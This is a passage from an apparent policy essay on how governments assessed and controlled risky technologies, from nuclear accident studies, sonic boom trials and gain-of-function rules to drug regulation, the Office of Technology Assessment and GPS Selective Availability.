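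Official estimates of damage then kept rising. In May 1956 Willard Libby, a Commission member, told the committee that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. This suggested that Anderson's ceiling was more than enough. A month later the Commission gave an upper figure of $900 million for a plant the size of the one Commonwealth Edison was planning in Illinois.

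The bill failed that summer for unrelated political reasons, and the committee asked for a fuller study. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre on Long Island, carried it out. According to the official abstract, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), known by its report number, WASH-740, assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat in a characteristic location. For the worst case, the analysts supposed that half the radioactive products in the core had escaped, without considering how the accident might start, and calculated where the wind would carry them and what dose people would receive. They estimated that such an accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage to property. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven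 Report (WASH-740)* gives the same figures. The contamination could affect 150,000 square miles, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*.

There was no record of reactor accidents from which to calculate the odds of this one. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts instead and put the chance at about one in a million for each year that a reactor ran. The Commission admitted that nobody "knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulating reactors, but he is critical of its predecessor.

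The odds of an accident matter as much as its size. If each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per year of the worst accident, a hundred reactors would cause on average one death every three years, but at one in 500 they would cause 680 deaths a year. The Commission later hired a company, Planning Research Corporation, to calculate the odds. From the few years of operating data, the company could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation.

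Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act with little debate in the summer of 1957, and it became law on 2 September. WASH-740 strengthened the case for it by showing that private insurance could not cover the worst accident. But Congress kept the $500 million ceiling that Ramey had picked a year earlier. Private insurance brought the total to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage.

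Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the committee, had objected in 1956 that government cover would let companies take undue risks with public safety. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully insure the plants, and he wanted reactors built at isolated government sites until engineers knew more. Holifield was right that the Act removed a check, since a company that cannot insure a plant has a reason to make it safer or build it elsewhere. But insurers also had no accident record from which to set a price, so their caution did not prove that reactors were unsafe.

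The Price-Anderson Act is still in force, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurance pool at more than $16 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), Congress would have to approve any payment beyond that amount, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

### Burying WASH-740

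Opponents of nuclear power constantly quoted WASH-740, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked the Commission to update it. Reactors had grown since 1957 and held more radioactive material, so the new worst case was far larger, with 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The Commission again looked for estimates of how likely such an accident was, to put these figures in context. Besides Planning Research's figure, it obtained an estimate of between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the regulatory staff judged them useless. The Commission released the update in 1973, only after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

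By then the Commission had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the odds of an accident properly. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies can combine, and multiplied the failure rates of the parts along each path. The Commission's general manager hoped that the result would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey, who had become a commissioner, wanted Rasmussen to show that accidents were unlikely before studying deaths, and said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life.

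The August 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a reactor accident at one in 17,000 for each year of operation, about 60 times the figure that experts had repeated since 1957. It also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large, sudden failures on which engineers had concentrated. Critics objected to the study's incomplete data and to its comparison of uncertain reactor risks with well-measured ones, such as air crashes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening.

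The calculation was therefore more useful for showing how a plant might fail than for proving that plants were safe. Both studies also covered only accidents at power plants. They left out harm to uranium miners, many of whom died of lung cancer, and harm from spent fuel, for which the United States still has no permanent storage site.

### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a crack like thunder. In the early 1960s the US government was helping to develop a supersonic airliner, and the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), now the Federal Aviation Administration, wanted to know whether people under the flight path would put up with the noise. The FAA could deliberately expose people to the noise and ask them about it, whereas Brookhaven's analysts could not test the harm they were studying in this way.

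The FAA chose Oklahoma City for sonic boom tests without consulting its elected officials or residents, according to Slate (2014). A quarter of local jobs were in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Between February and July 1964, military jets produced 1,253 booms over the city, usually eight a day. The FAA received 655 complaints in the first week.

*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports a survey by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times. The interviewers said the survey was about life in the area in general, and most people brought up the booms on their own. Engineers measured each boom's strength as the extra air pressure on the ground, in pounds per square foot (psf).

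| Period in 1964 | Median boom near the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could learn to live with eight a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 37% | 91% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

By the end, more than one resident in four could not accept the booms. Borsky thought louder booms explained most of the change, and he had a good test of this. Booms of about the same strength reached people close to the flight path in the first period, those 8 to 12 miles away in the second and those further out in the third. In each group, 37 or 38 per cent were seriously annoyed. If people had grown tired of the noise, the groups questioned later should have been more annoyed.

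The FAA logged about 12,400 complaint calls and 4,530 damage claims. Complaints alone would have badly understated the annoyance, because only one in twelve seriously annoyed residents ever called. Seven in ten did not know where to complain, and few expected complaining to help. Damage was harder to establish. Almost four in ten residents thought the booms had damaged their homes, but engineers found little in the test houses beyond faster cracking of paint, and the Air Force paid only 6 per cent of the claims.

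Borsky's summary says that the "overwhelming majority" felt they could learn to live with the booms. This is a generous description of 73 per cent, which includes people who said only that they "might". The main results exclude the 29 per cent of residents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed, because they might have hidden their own annoyance. Including them raises the share who could accept the booms to about 78 per cent.

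Nobody had decided beforehand how large a majority of residents had to accept the booms before the government could call them acceptable. Gordon Bain, who ran the FAA's supersonic programme, and John Dunning, dean of engineering at Columbia University, admitted this in a commentary printed with the Borsky report, and left the question open. Among residents who thought the airliner and the local booms necessary, 92 per cent could accept eight booms a day, against 57 per cent of those who thought neither necessary. Borsky suggested a vigorous public information campaign, which might have raised acceptance without reducing the noise.

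The trial had no booms at night, although the few people who slept during the day were among the most annoyed. The jets were much smaller than an airliner, and residents knew that the noise would stop in July. In 1971, scientists warned that exhaust from a supersonic fleet might thin the ozone layer, a harm that no survey on the ground could have detected.

### From a ban to a noise limit

Congress stopped paying for the airliner in March 1971, after the Senate voted 51 to 46 against it. Opponents objected to its cost as well as its noise, so the Oklahoma City results were one argument among several. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorisation. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to replace that rule, explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom,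 and that the agency could not yet monitor or control booms well. The agency therefore limited speed instead of noise.

The ban protected people under the flight path, but it applied to quiet and loud supersonic aircraft alike, so manufacturers had little reason to design quiet ones for routes over land. The FAA had foreseen that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it let companies apply for permission to test them.

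On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to take steps to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and to set an interim noise standard. The agency announced its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months after that deadline. The proposal would allow such flights if the boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 psf, about a tenth of the median boom in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. Operators would have to show by measurement, modelling or other means that they could stay within the limit. They could then fly without asking permission for each flight.

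The FAA expects its proposed change to save about $2.4 million in paperwork costs, but it could not estimate what operators would spend on keeping flights quiet. NASA built the X-59 research aircraft partly to fly it over American towns and survey residents about its much softer sonic boom. This would repeat the Oklahoma City survey at a more useful noise level. The FAA proposed its limit before NASA had completed that work.

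The FAA has also reduced scrutiny of test flights. In August 2026 it adopted an Air Force exclusion that lets certain supersonic tests go ahead without a full environmental review, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The FAA did not seek public comment before adopting it. Unusual circumstances can still require more analysis. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reports that members of Congress have submitted amendments to the annual defence bill that would direct the FAA to revise its supersonic rules. The 1973 ban remains law until the FAA issues a final rule.

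### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In genetic engineering, scientists judged the danger before officials did. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They had no accident data on organisms that did not yet exist, so they ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be instead of trying to calculate odds. They recommended stricter precautions for higher-ranked experiments and advised against a few altogether.

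The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976 and required the institutions it funded to follow them. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules as the organisms proved less dangerous than some biologists had feared. Ranking experiments let research continue while scientists learned more about the risks, and the rankings were easy to revise.

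The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda so that the meeting could agree on safety. The public also had little say. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, halted some of the work until a panel of residents had studied it. The panel, which had no experts in the field, recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards.

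Federal policy on deliberately making pathogens more dangerous came much later. In 2012, after the bird flu experiments, agencies began checking for certain kinds of work, but the checks set no limit on acceptable danger. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled anthrax they wrongly believed was dead, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building near Washington. That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or easier to catch through the air. The NIH later exempted about half of the projects it had stopped.

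Scientists' estimates of the risk differed enormously. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, multiplied the recorded rate of infections in high-security laboratories by the chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic. They estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu teams, argued that they had ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. He calculated that such an accident would happen less than once in tens of billions of years. Neither side could test its estimate, just as regulators in the 1960s could not test theirs for reactors.

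The government had paused the work to commission an estimate of its own. The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a research company in Maryland, which delivered a report of about a thousand pages in 2016. Its analysts modelled how an accident could lead to an infected worker, then a local outbreak, then a global one. Laboratories kept too few records of human error to support firm estimates of absolute risk, so the analysts mainly compared each modified virus with its natural relative. The comparison could show which changes would make an accident worse, but not whether the work as a whole was safe enough.

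Gryphon could estimate the risk of accidents in numbers, but it could describe most benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of new strains, only in words. Its estimates of the risk of theft depended on guesses about people's motives. Officials therefore had no single figure for the net benefit of an experiment. In May 2016, the government's advisory board concluded more narrowly that only a small subset of the experiments carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight.

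The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review such projects before funding them. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Critics objected that the funding agency chose which proposals reached the panel, which let staff with an interest in the research decide how much scrutiny it got.

The Covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a Chinese laboratory, made research on dangerous pathogens a political issue again. In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy that would replace the earlier ones in May 2025. It covered more pathogens and made researchers and their institutions responsible for recognising risky work at the start. It divided this work into two categories and required stricter review of work that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

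On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could have serious consequences for society. The order also ended support for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they had not issued a new one when the deadline passed in September 2025. The 2014 pause had allowed time for a study of risks and benefits, but the 2025 suspension came with no such study. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money, which earlier policies had mostly not covered.

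### Lost jobs

In 1964, the year of the Oklahoma City trial, Congress also set up a commission to find out whether automation was destroying jobs. Unemployment had been above 5 per cent every year since 1958, and many people blamed computers and automatic machinery. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had 14 members, including the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer company IBM, and the economist Robert Solow.

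The commissioners reasoned that if machines were replacing workers much faster than before, output per hour should have jumped. They found that it had grown by about 2 per cent a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. At the old rate, output per hour would double in 35 years, and at the new rate in 22. The commission called this an increase but not a revolution. Its report of February 1966 concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission held that total spending in the economy determined how many people had jobs, while technology and education helped determine who was out of work.

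The report led to little, partly because the problem seemed to have gone away. After a tax cut in 1964 and rising spending on the Vietnam War, unemployment fell to 3.8 per cent in the month the report appeared. The commission's main proposals, which included public jobs for the hard to employ, a minimum income for every family and two more years of free education, were expensive, and the war was competing for the money. The commission also blamed unemployment on weak demand, which gave officials a reason to raise demand but none to restrict or redesign any particular machine.

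National averages were a poor measure of harm to particular people. A 50-year-old miner who lost his job to a machine and never found another would not show up in them if a younger person found work elsewhere. The commissioners knew this and recommended help for displaced workers. They also proposed "social accounts" to record the human costs and benefits of economic change, which national income figures leave out. Senator Walter Mondale introduced a bill along those lines in 1967. Congress never enacted it, but it created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972.

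## The case for assessing first, and what delay costs

Brookhaven's accident study and the Oklahoma City trial both came after the US government had committed itself to the technology in question. The case for assessing first is that officials should estimate harm to society before that commitment, and before they work out what an adversary would gain. The argument has four steps:

1. Those who release a technology do not bear all the harm it causes. A company counts its sales and the lawsuits it expects to lose, but not what its neighbours or its competitors' workers lose.
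2. Some harm is permanent. Nobody can recall a design once others have copied it, and compensation cannot undo an injury.
3. Control is cheapest at the start. Later, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it means changing them too.
4. A government should therefore look for serious harm while it can still alter the technology or refuse it at little cost.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth follows only if an early assessment can find the harm and costs less than the harm it prevents. Most of the disagreement, including the 2026 dispute over proposals to pace AI development, concerns these two conditions.

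### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, doubted that an early assessment could find the harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is new, a government can easily change it but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

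Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By 1980 everyone could see the damage, but whole economies depended on the car. Collingridge called this dependence "entrenchment".

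Planners can also cause entrenchment without meaning to. Collingridge described electricity planners who build too many power stations because they fear a shortage more than a surplus. Customers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, so demand grows as forecast and the planners build again. At every stage, saving energy looks riskier than building more stations.

Collingridge thought early forecasts were hopeless, although people often cite his dilemma as a reason to forecast better. He wanted governments to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep several alternatives available. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also wanted governments to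 keep monitoring technologies after they had become entrenched, and warned against relying on a few dominant experts. In the 1930s, one leading authority's findings had led others to accept an incorrect safe limit for exposure to lead.

Croy objects that following this advice requires the forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1990 an engineer could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of petrol cars. Croy would want some of the designs under development to be easy to correct, but not necessarily all of them.

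Croy's point about degrees of ignorance supports early assessment where a new technology resembles an old one. Where the technology is unlike earlier ones, Collingridge's advice is more useful, and it supports small releases that a government can reverse. Publishing a weapon design is neither small nor reversible, and Collingridge thought governments should avoid decisions they could not take in small steps.

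### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution. They considered whether a government should develop a piece of wilderness. If it builds on the land, it cannot restore the wilderness, whatever it learns later. If it waits, it keeps both choices and can use new information to decide. They concluded that waiting therefore has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits, and that even an official who does not mind risk should count it. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

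This value exists only if there is something to learn during the delay. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption often fails for new technologies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, their effects become evident only as people deploy them and build them into social and economic life. A government that bans a new product outright may know no more about it five years later. A trial in one city, or a release to a few users, can produce the information while limiting any damage.

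Delay can also be hard to end. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, governments rarely repeal regulations, so the decision to regulate is difficult to reverse. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, for example, is still in force.

Suppose that releasing a hypothetical technology brings a benefit of 10 with probability 0.9 and an irreversible loss of 50 with probability 0.1. The expected value of releasing it at once is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an official who cannot assess the technology should release it.

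Suppose an assessment delays release, reducing the benefit from 10 to 9, but catches a share *s* of the harmful cases, which the official then blocks. On average, the delay reduces the benefit by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the assessment avoids 0.1 × 50 × *s* = 5*s* of harm. The assessment is worthwhile if 5*s* is more than 0.9, which means catching more than 18 per cent of the harmful cases.

Assessors also wrongly block some harmless cases. If they block a tenth of them, the government loses a further 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81. The total loss is then 1.71, and the assessment has to catch more than 34 per cent of the harmful cases to be worth doing. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions.

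| Assumption | Share of harmful cases the assessment must catch |
|---|---|
| Original numbers, no harmless cases blocked | More than 18% |
| A tenth of harmless cases blocked | More than 34% |
| Loss of 25 instead of 50 | More than 36% |
| Loss of 5 instead of 50 | Cannot pay, even if it catches all |
| Chance of harm of 1% instead of 10% | Cannot pay, even if it catches all |

The last three rows assume that the assessors never block a harmless technology. A loss of 5 might represent a harm that the government can spot and stop soon after release. Collingridge preferred technologies whose harms could be corrected in this way. The argument for assessing first is therefore strongest when the possible loss is large, permanent and not too unlikely. With the original loss of 50, even a perfect assessment is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 2 per cent.

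Foreign availability weakens the argument too. If someone abroad releases half of the harmful technologies that the government blocks, and they do the same damage as if the government had allowed them, the assessment has to catch twice as many to be worthwhile.

### The drug rules of 1962

Drug regulation is the best-studied case of a government assessing a product before allowing its release. Under an American law of 1938, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the drug worked and let the FDA supervise tests on people. It removed the time limit too, so a company could no longer sell a new drug until the agency approved it.

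Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market under the old law because she thought the testing inadequate. But the company that hoped to sell it in the United States had already given out more than 2.5 million tablets for trials, and doctors had given them to about 20,000 patients. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that ten deformed babies were born to American women who had taken tablets from domestic sources.

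In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how the new rules affected the introduction of new chemical entities, which are drugs with a formula that no company has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Based on the growth of the market for medicines, he calculated that companies would have kept introducing about 41 a year without the new rules, and he attributed the whole difference to the rules.

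Peltzman considered whether the lost drugs might have been worthless. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, he reasoned, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned better, but they hardly did. Hospitals, which should have been harder to fool, were buying new drugs almost as heavily as the general public within four years.

Peltzman estimated that patients were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached them, and about $50 million a year from weaker price competition. He estimated that they saved at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and thought the true figure was less than half of that. He compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

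The FDA replied at Senate hearings chaired by Senator Gaylord Nelson in 1973. Its officials said the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model already allowed for, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. They said no valuable drug was missing from the American market, but they counted only drugs "known to be safe and effective", which in practice meant drugs whose evidence satisfied the FDA. They refused to put a dollar value on human life, yet asserted that the benefits of regulation far outweighed its costs.

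Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate also covered drugs companies had never developed. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, because American patients were better off waiting for it. It damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some British patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

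William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, made a more persuasive case by comparing the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs early than it had lost through side effects. In 1974 the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs admitted that some drugs sold abroad offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and said American standards made some lag inevitable. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, and its own staff blamed one official who distrusted everything companies told him.

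Peltzman's study is weakest where it attributes the whole fall in new drugs to the rules. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law, and better science might have made testing more expensive.

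To separate them, Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same science but looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the 1962 law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug and that other causes explain the rest of the American decline. The true loss was probably well below Peltzman's estimate, but still large.

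Even a correct estimate of that loss would not show that the rules did more harm than good, because Peltzman left safety out of his 1973 article. In separate work he judged that the rules had brought no significant safety benefit so far, but Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative. A later rebuttal, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, adds that without a referee, cheap, poor trials drive out expensive, good ones. If so, compulsory assessment produces knowledge that companies would not otherwise pay for.

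Seidman also noticed a bias that affects every kind of release decision. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and their families can testify before Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said his staff could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. Officials under this pressure have good reason to delay too much, although officials who depend on an industry's goodwill have reasons to delay too little.

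### Fifteen years for a mobile phone licence

The delay in licensing mobile phones cost a great deal, and the government learned little about harm from it. In 1947, engineers at Bell Laboratories proposed the basic idea of dividing a city into small cells, each with its own low-power transmitter, so that many callers could use the same radio frequencies at once. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the American airwaves, began to consider setting aside enough frequencies for such a system in 1968. Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983, after Japan and the Nordic countries had started theirs.

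In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated that the delay had cost the United States about $86 billion. Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later estimated that by the mid-1990s consumers were gaining up to about $50 billion a year from mobile phones. Both estimates depend on how many people would have bought the service earlier, and at what price. Phones in the mid-1970s would have been larger and more expensive than those of 1983, so the higher figures are probably too high, but even a quarter of $86 billion would be a large loss from a licensing decision.

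The FCC spent those years deciding how much spectrum to take from television and whether AT&T should have a monopoly or face competitors, not studying harm to society. The case therefore shows how much delay can cost, but not that an assessment of harm would have taken as long. Assessors in 1968 could have predicted little about drivers distracted by their phones, and they would have missed most of the benefits too.

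### What secrecy costs science

Withholding knowledge does harm that is harder to measure. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* describes several examples. Scientists repeat work that others have already done in secret. Few people, and perhaps no experts in the subject, review a classified result, so mistakes survive. Researchers in other fields never see ideas they could have used. Scientists who cannot publish also miss out on recognition from their peers, and a 1970 Pentagon report found that secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the most capable people.

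Secrecy gains less time in basic research than officials tend to assume. Within a few weeks in the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries made the neutron measurements that Szilard wanted to keep secret. By the end of 1940, scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany, France, Britain and Japan were all studying uranium for military purposes. A 1946 report on American wartime science, which Quist quotes, concluded that enemy scientists had often discovered closely guarded techniques for themselves, and that secrecy "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage."

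Quist grants that secrecy in basic research is occasionally worthwhile, especially in wartime, but he doesn't estimate how much science it prevented. The only cost he can quantify is administrative, about $5.2 billion for the US government and its contractors in fiscal year 2000.

The economist Daniel Gross came closer to a measurement by studying the more than 11,000 patent applications that the American government placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view, but as a result other inventors built on them less and later.

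### The patents Bell had to give away

Companies that control a technology bear only part of the harm it causes and collect only part of its benefits. A 1956 settlement provides a measure of the benefits they miss. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. To end the case, AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. The agreement covered nearly 8,000 patents, more than 1% of all American patents then in force, including some in chemistry and electronics as well as telephones.

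In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer compared how often later inventors cited Bell's patents and similar patents from other companies. In the five years after the settlement, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent more than the comparison would predict. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. There was no increase in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market and a rival with a free licence had few customers to sell to.

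This is good evidence that wider access produces inventions the owner would not have made. But Bell's patents were already public, so the settlement released only the right to use them, not the knowledge itself. The researchers also did not try to measure harm from the additional inventions.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress tried for 23 years to assess technologies without delaying them. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972, partly because members had struggled to judge the executive branch's claims about projects such as the supersonic airliner. The office opened in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it and approved its larger studies. Congressional committees requested most of the studies.

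A full study usually took between one and two years. The staff appointed a panel of outside experts, companies and interest groups, who criticised drafts but did not have to agree with one another. The staff then wrote the report, which set out several policies that Congress might adopt and the probable effects of each. The office did not recommend one over the others, which helped it work for both parties. By 1995 it had about 200 employees and a budget of roughly $22 million a year, and had produced some 750 reports.

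The office had no power to stop or delay anything, so its influence depended on whether Congress used its work. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence that lie detectors could screen employees reliably, and in 1988 Congress prohibited most private employers from using them that way. Also in 1988, the office warned that software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence system might fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it. Congress was already sceptical of the system, so it is difficult to say how much difference the warning made.

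Many supporters of missile defence saw the office as an ally of the Democrats. Others complained that its reports arrived after the votes they were meant to inform, and that Congress could get the same advice from its own research service, its auditors or the National Academies. When Republicans won both houses in November 1994, they promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was small and had little support among voters. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative from New York and former head of the glass company Corning, led a failed attempt to save a smaller version, and the office closed in September 1995.

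Closing the office saved about $22 million a year, far less than any of the estimates of the cost of delay. The office's studies ran alongside the technologies they examined, so they caused almost no delay. In the worked example, an assessment that causes no delay and blocks nothing harmless is worthwhile if it catches any harmful case. But it catches a case only if somebody with the power to act reads it in time.

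Congress never repealed the 1972 law, but has not funded the office since. In 2002 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress, began doing a few technology assessments of its own, starting with fingerprint and face recognition at the borders. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. That year the House of Representatives also voted to fund the old office again, but the funding was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

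Several European parliaments copied the American model and kept it. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989 and its German counterpart from 1990. Like the American office, they advise legislators and cannot hold back a product.

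## Choosing between full release, partial release and refusal

An official who has weighed the benefits and harms still has to decide how much to release. Full release cannot be undone. Bell, for example, could not take back what it had taught its licensees about making transistors. Refusal can be reversed later, but until then nobody outside gets the benefits. Governments have therefore often chosen partial release. They have released a worse version, set limits according to what foreigners already sell, chosen who may have the technology, or handed it over in return for a promise.

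### Reduced quality: GPS

Global Positioning System satellites broadcast precise time signals, and a receiver works out its position from how long the signals of several satellites take to arrive. The US military deployed the system over two decades for more than $10 billion, according to *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995). The satellites send an encrypted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everyone else.

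On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) promised to make GPS available to civilian aircraft once it became operational, which it expected in 1988. The promise did not cover how accurate the service would be.

The Pentagon wanted to keep the best accuracy for itself, so on 25 March 1990 it began adding a deliberate error, called Selective Availability, to the open GPS signal. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, an official briefing from 2000, explains that the satellites varied their clock signals and broadcast inaccurate orbit data in a coded pattern. Military receivers with the right key could remove the error, so 95 per cent of their positions should fall within about 21 metres of the true location, compared with about 100 metres for civilian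 receivers.

Six months later, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War, the Pentagon set the error to zero because it had too few military receivers and many of its own troops relied on civilian ones. It restored the error on 1 July 1991, after the war.

Civilians soon found a way around it. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its known position with the one GPS gives. The difference is the error, and a transmitter can broadcast it to other receivers in the area, which subtract it. This technique, differential correction, gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres. *The Global Positioning System* (Dyment, 1995), a consultant's forecast, priced a service accurate to about one metre at $50 to $150 a month. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were also planning services to correct the error, which a third government agency was creating.

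Two 1995 studies for the government disagreed about what to do about the error. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) recommended that the Pentagon set the error to zero immediately and, after three years, give up the ability to restore it. It argued that any enemy able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a correction station. Such stations were cheap, took less than an hour to install and were hard to find. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, also broadcast an open signal with no deliberate error. The report advised the military to jam satellite signals over the battlefield instead, which would deny an enemy the corrected signals as well.

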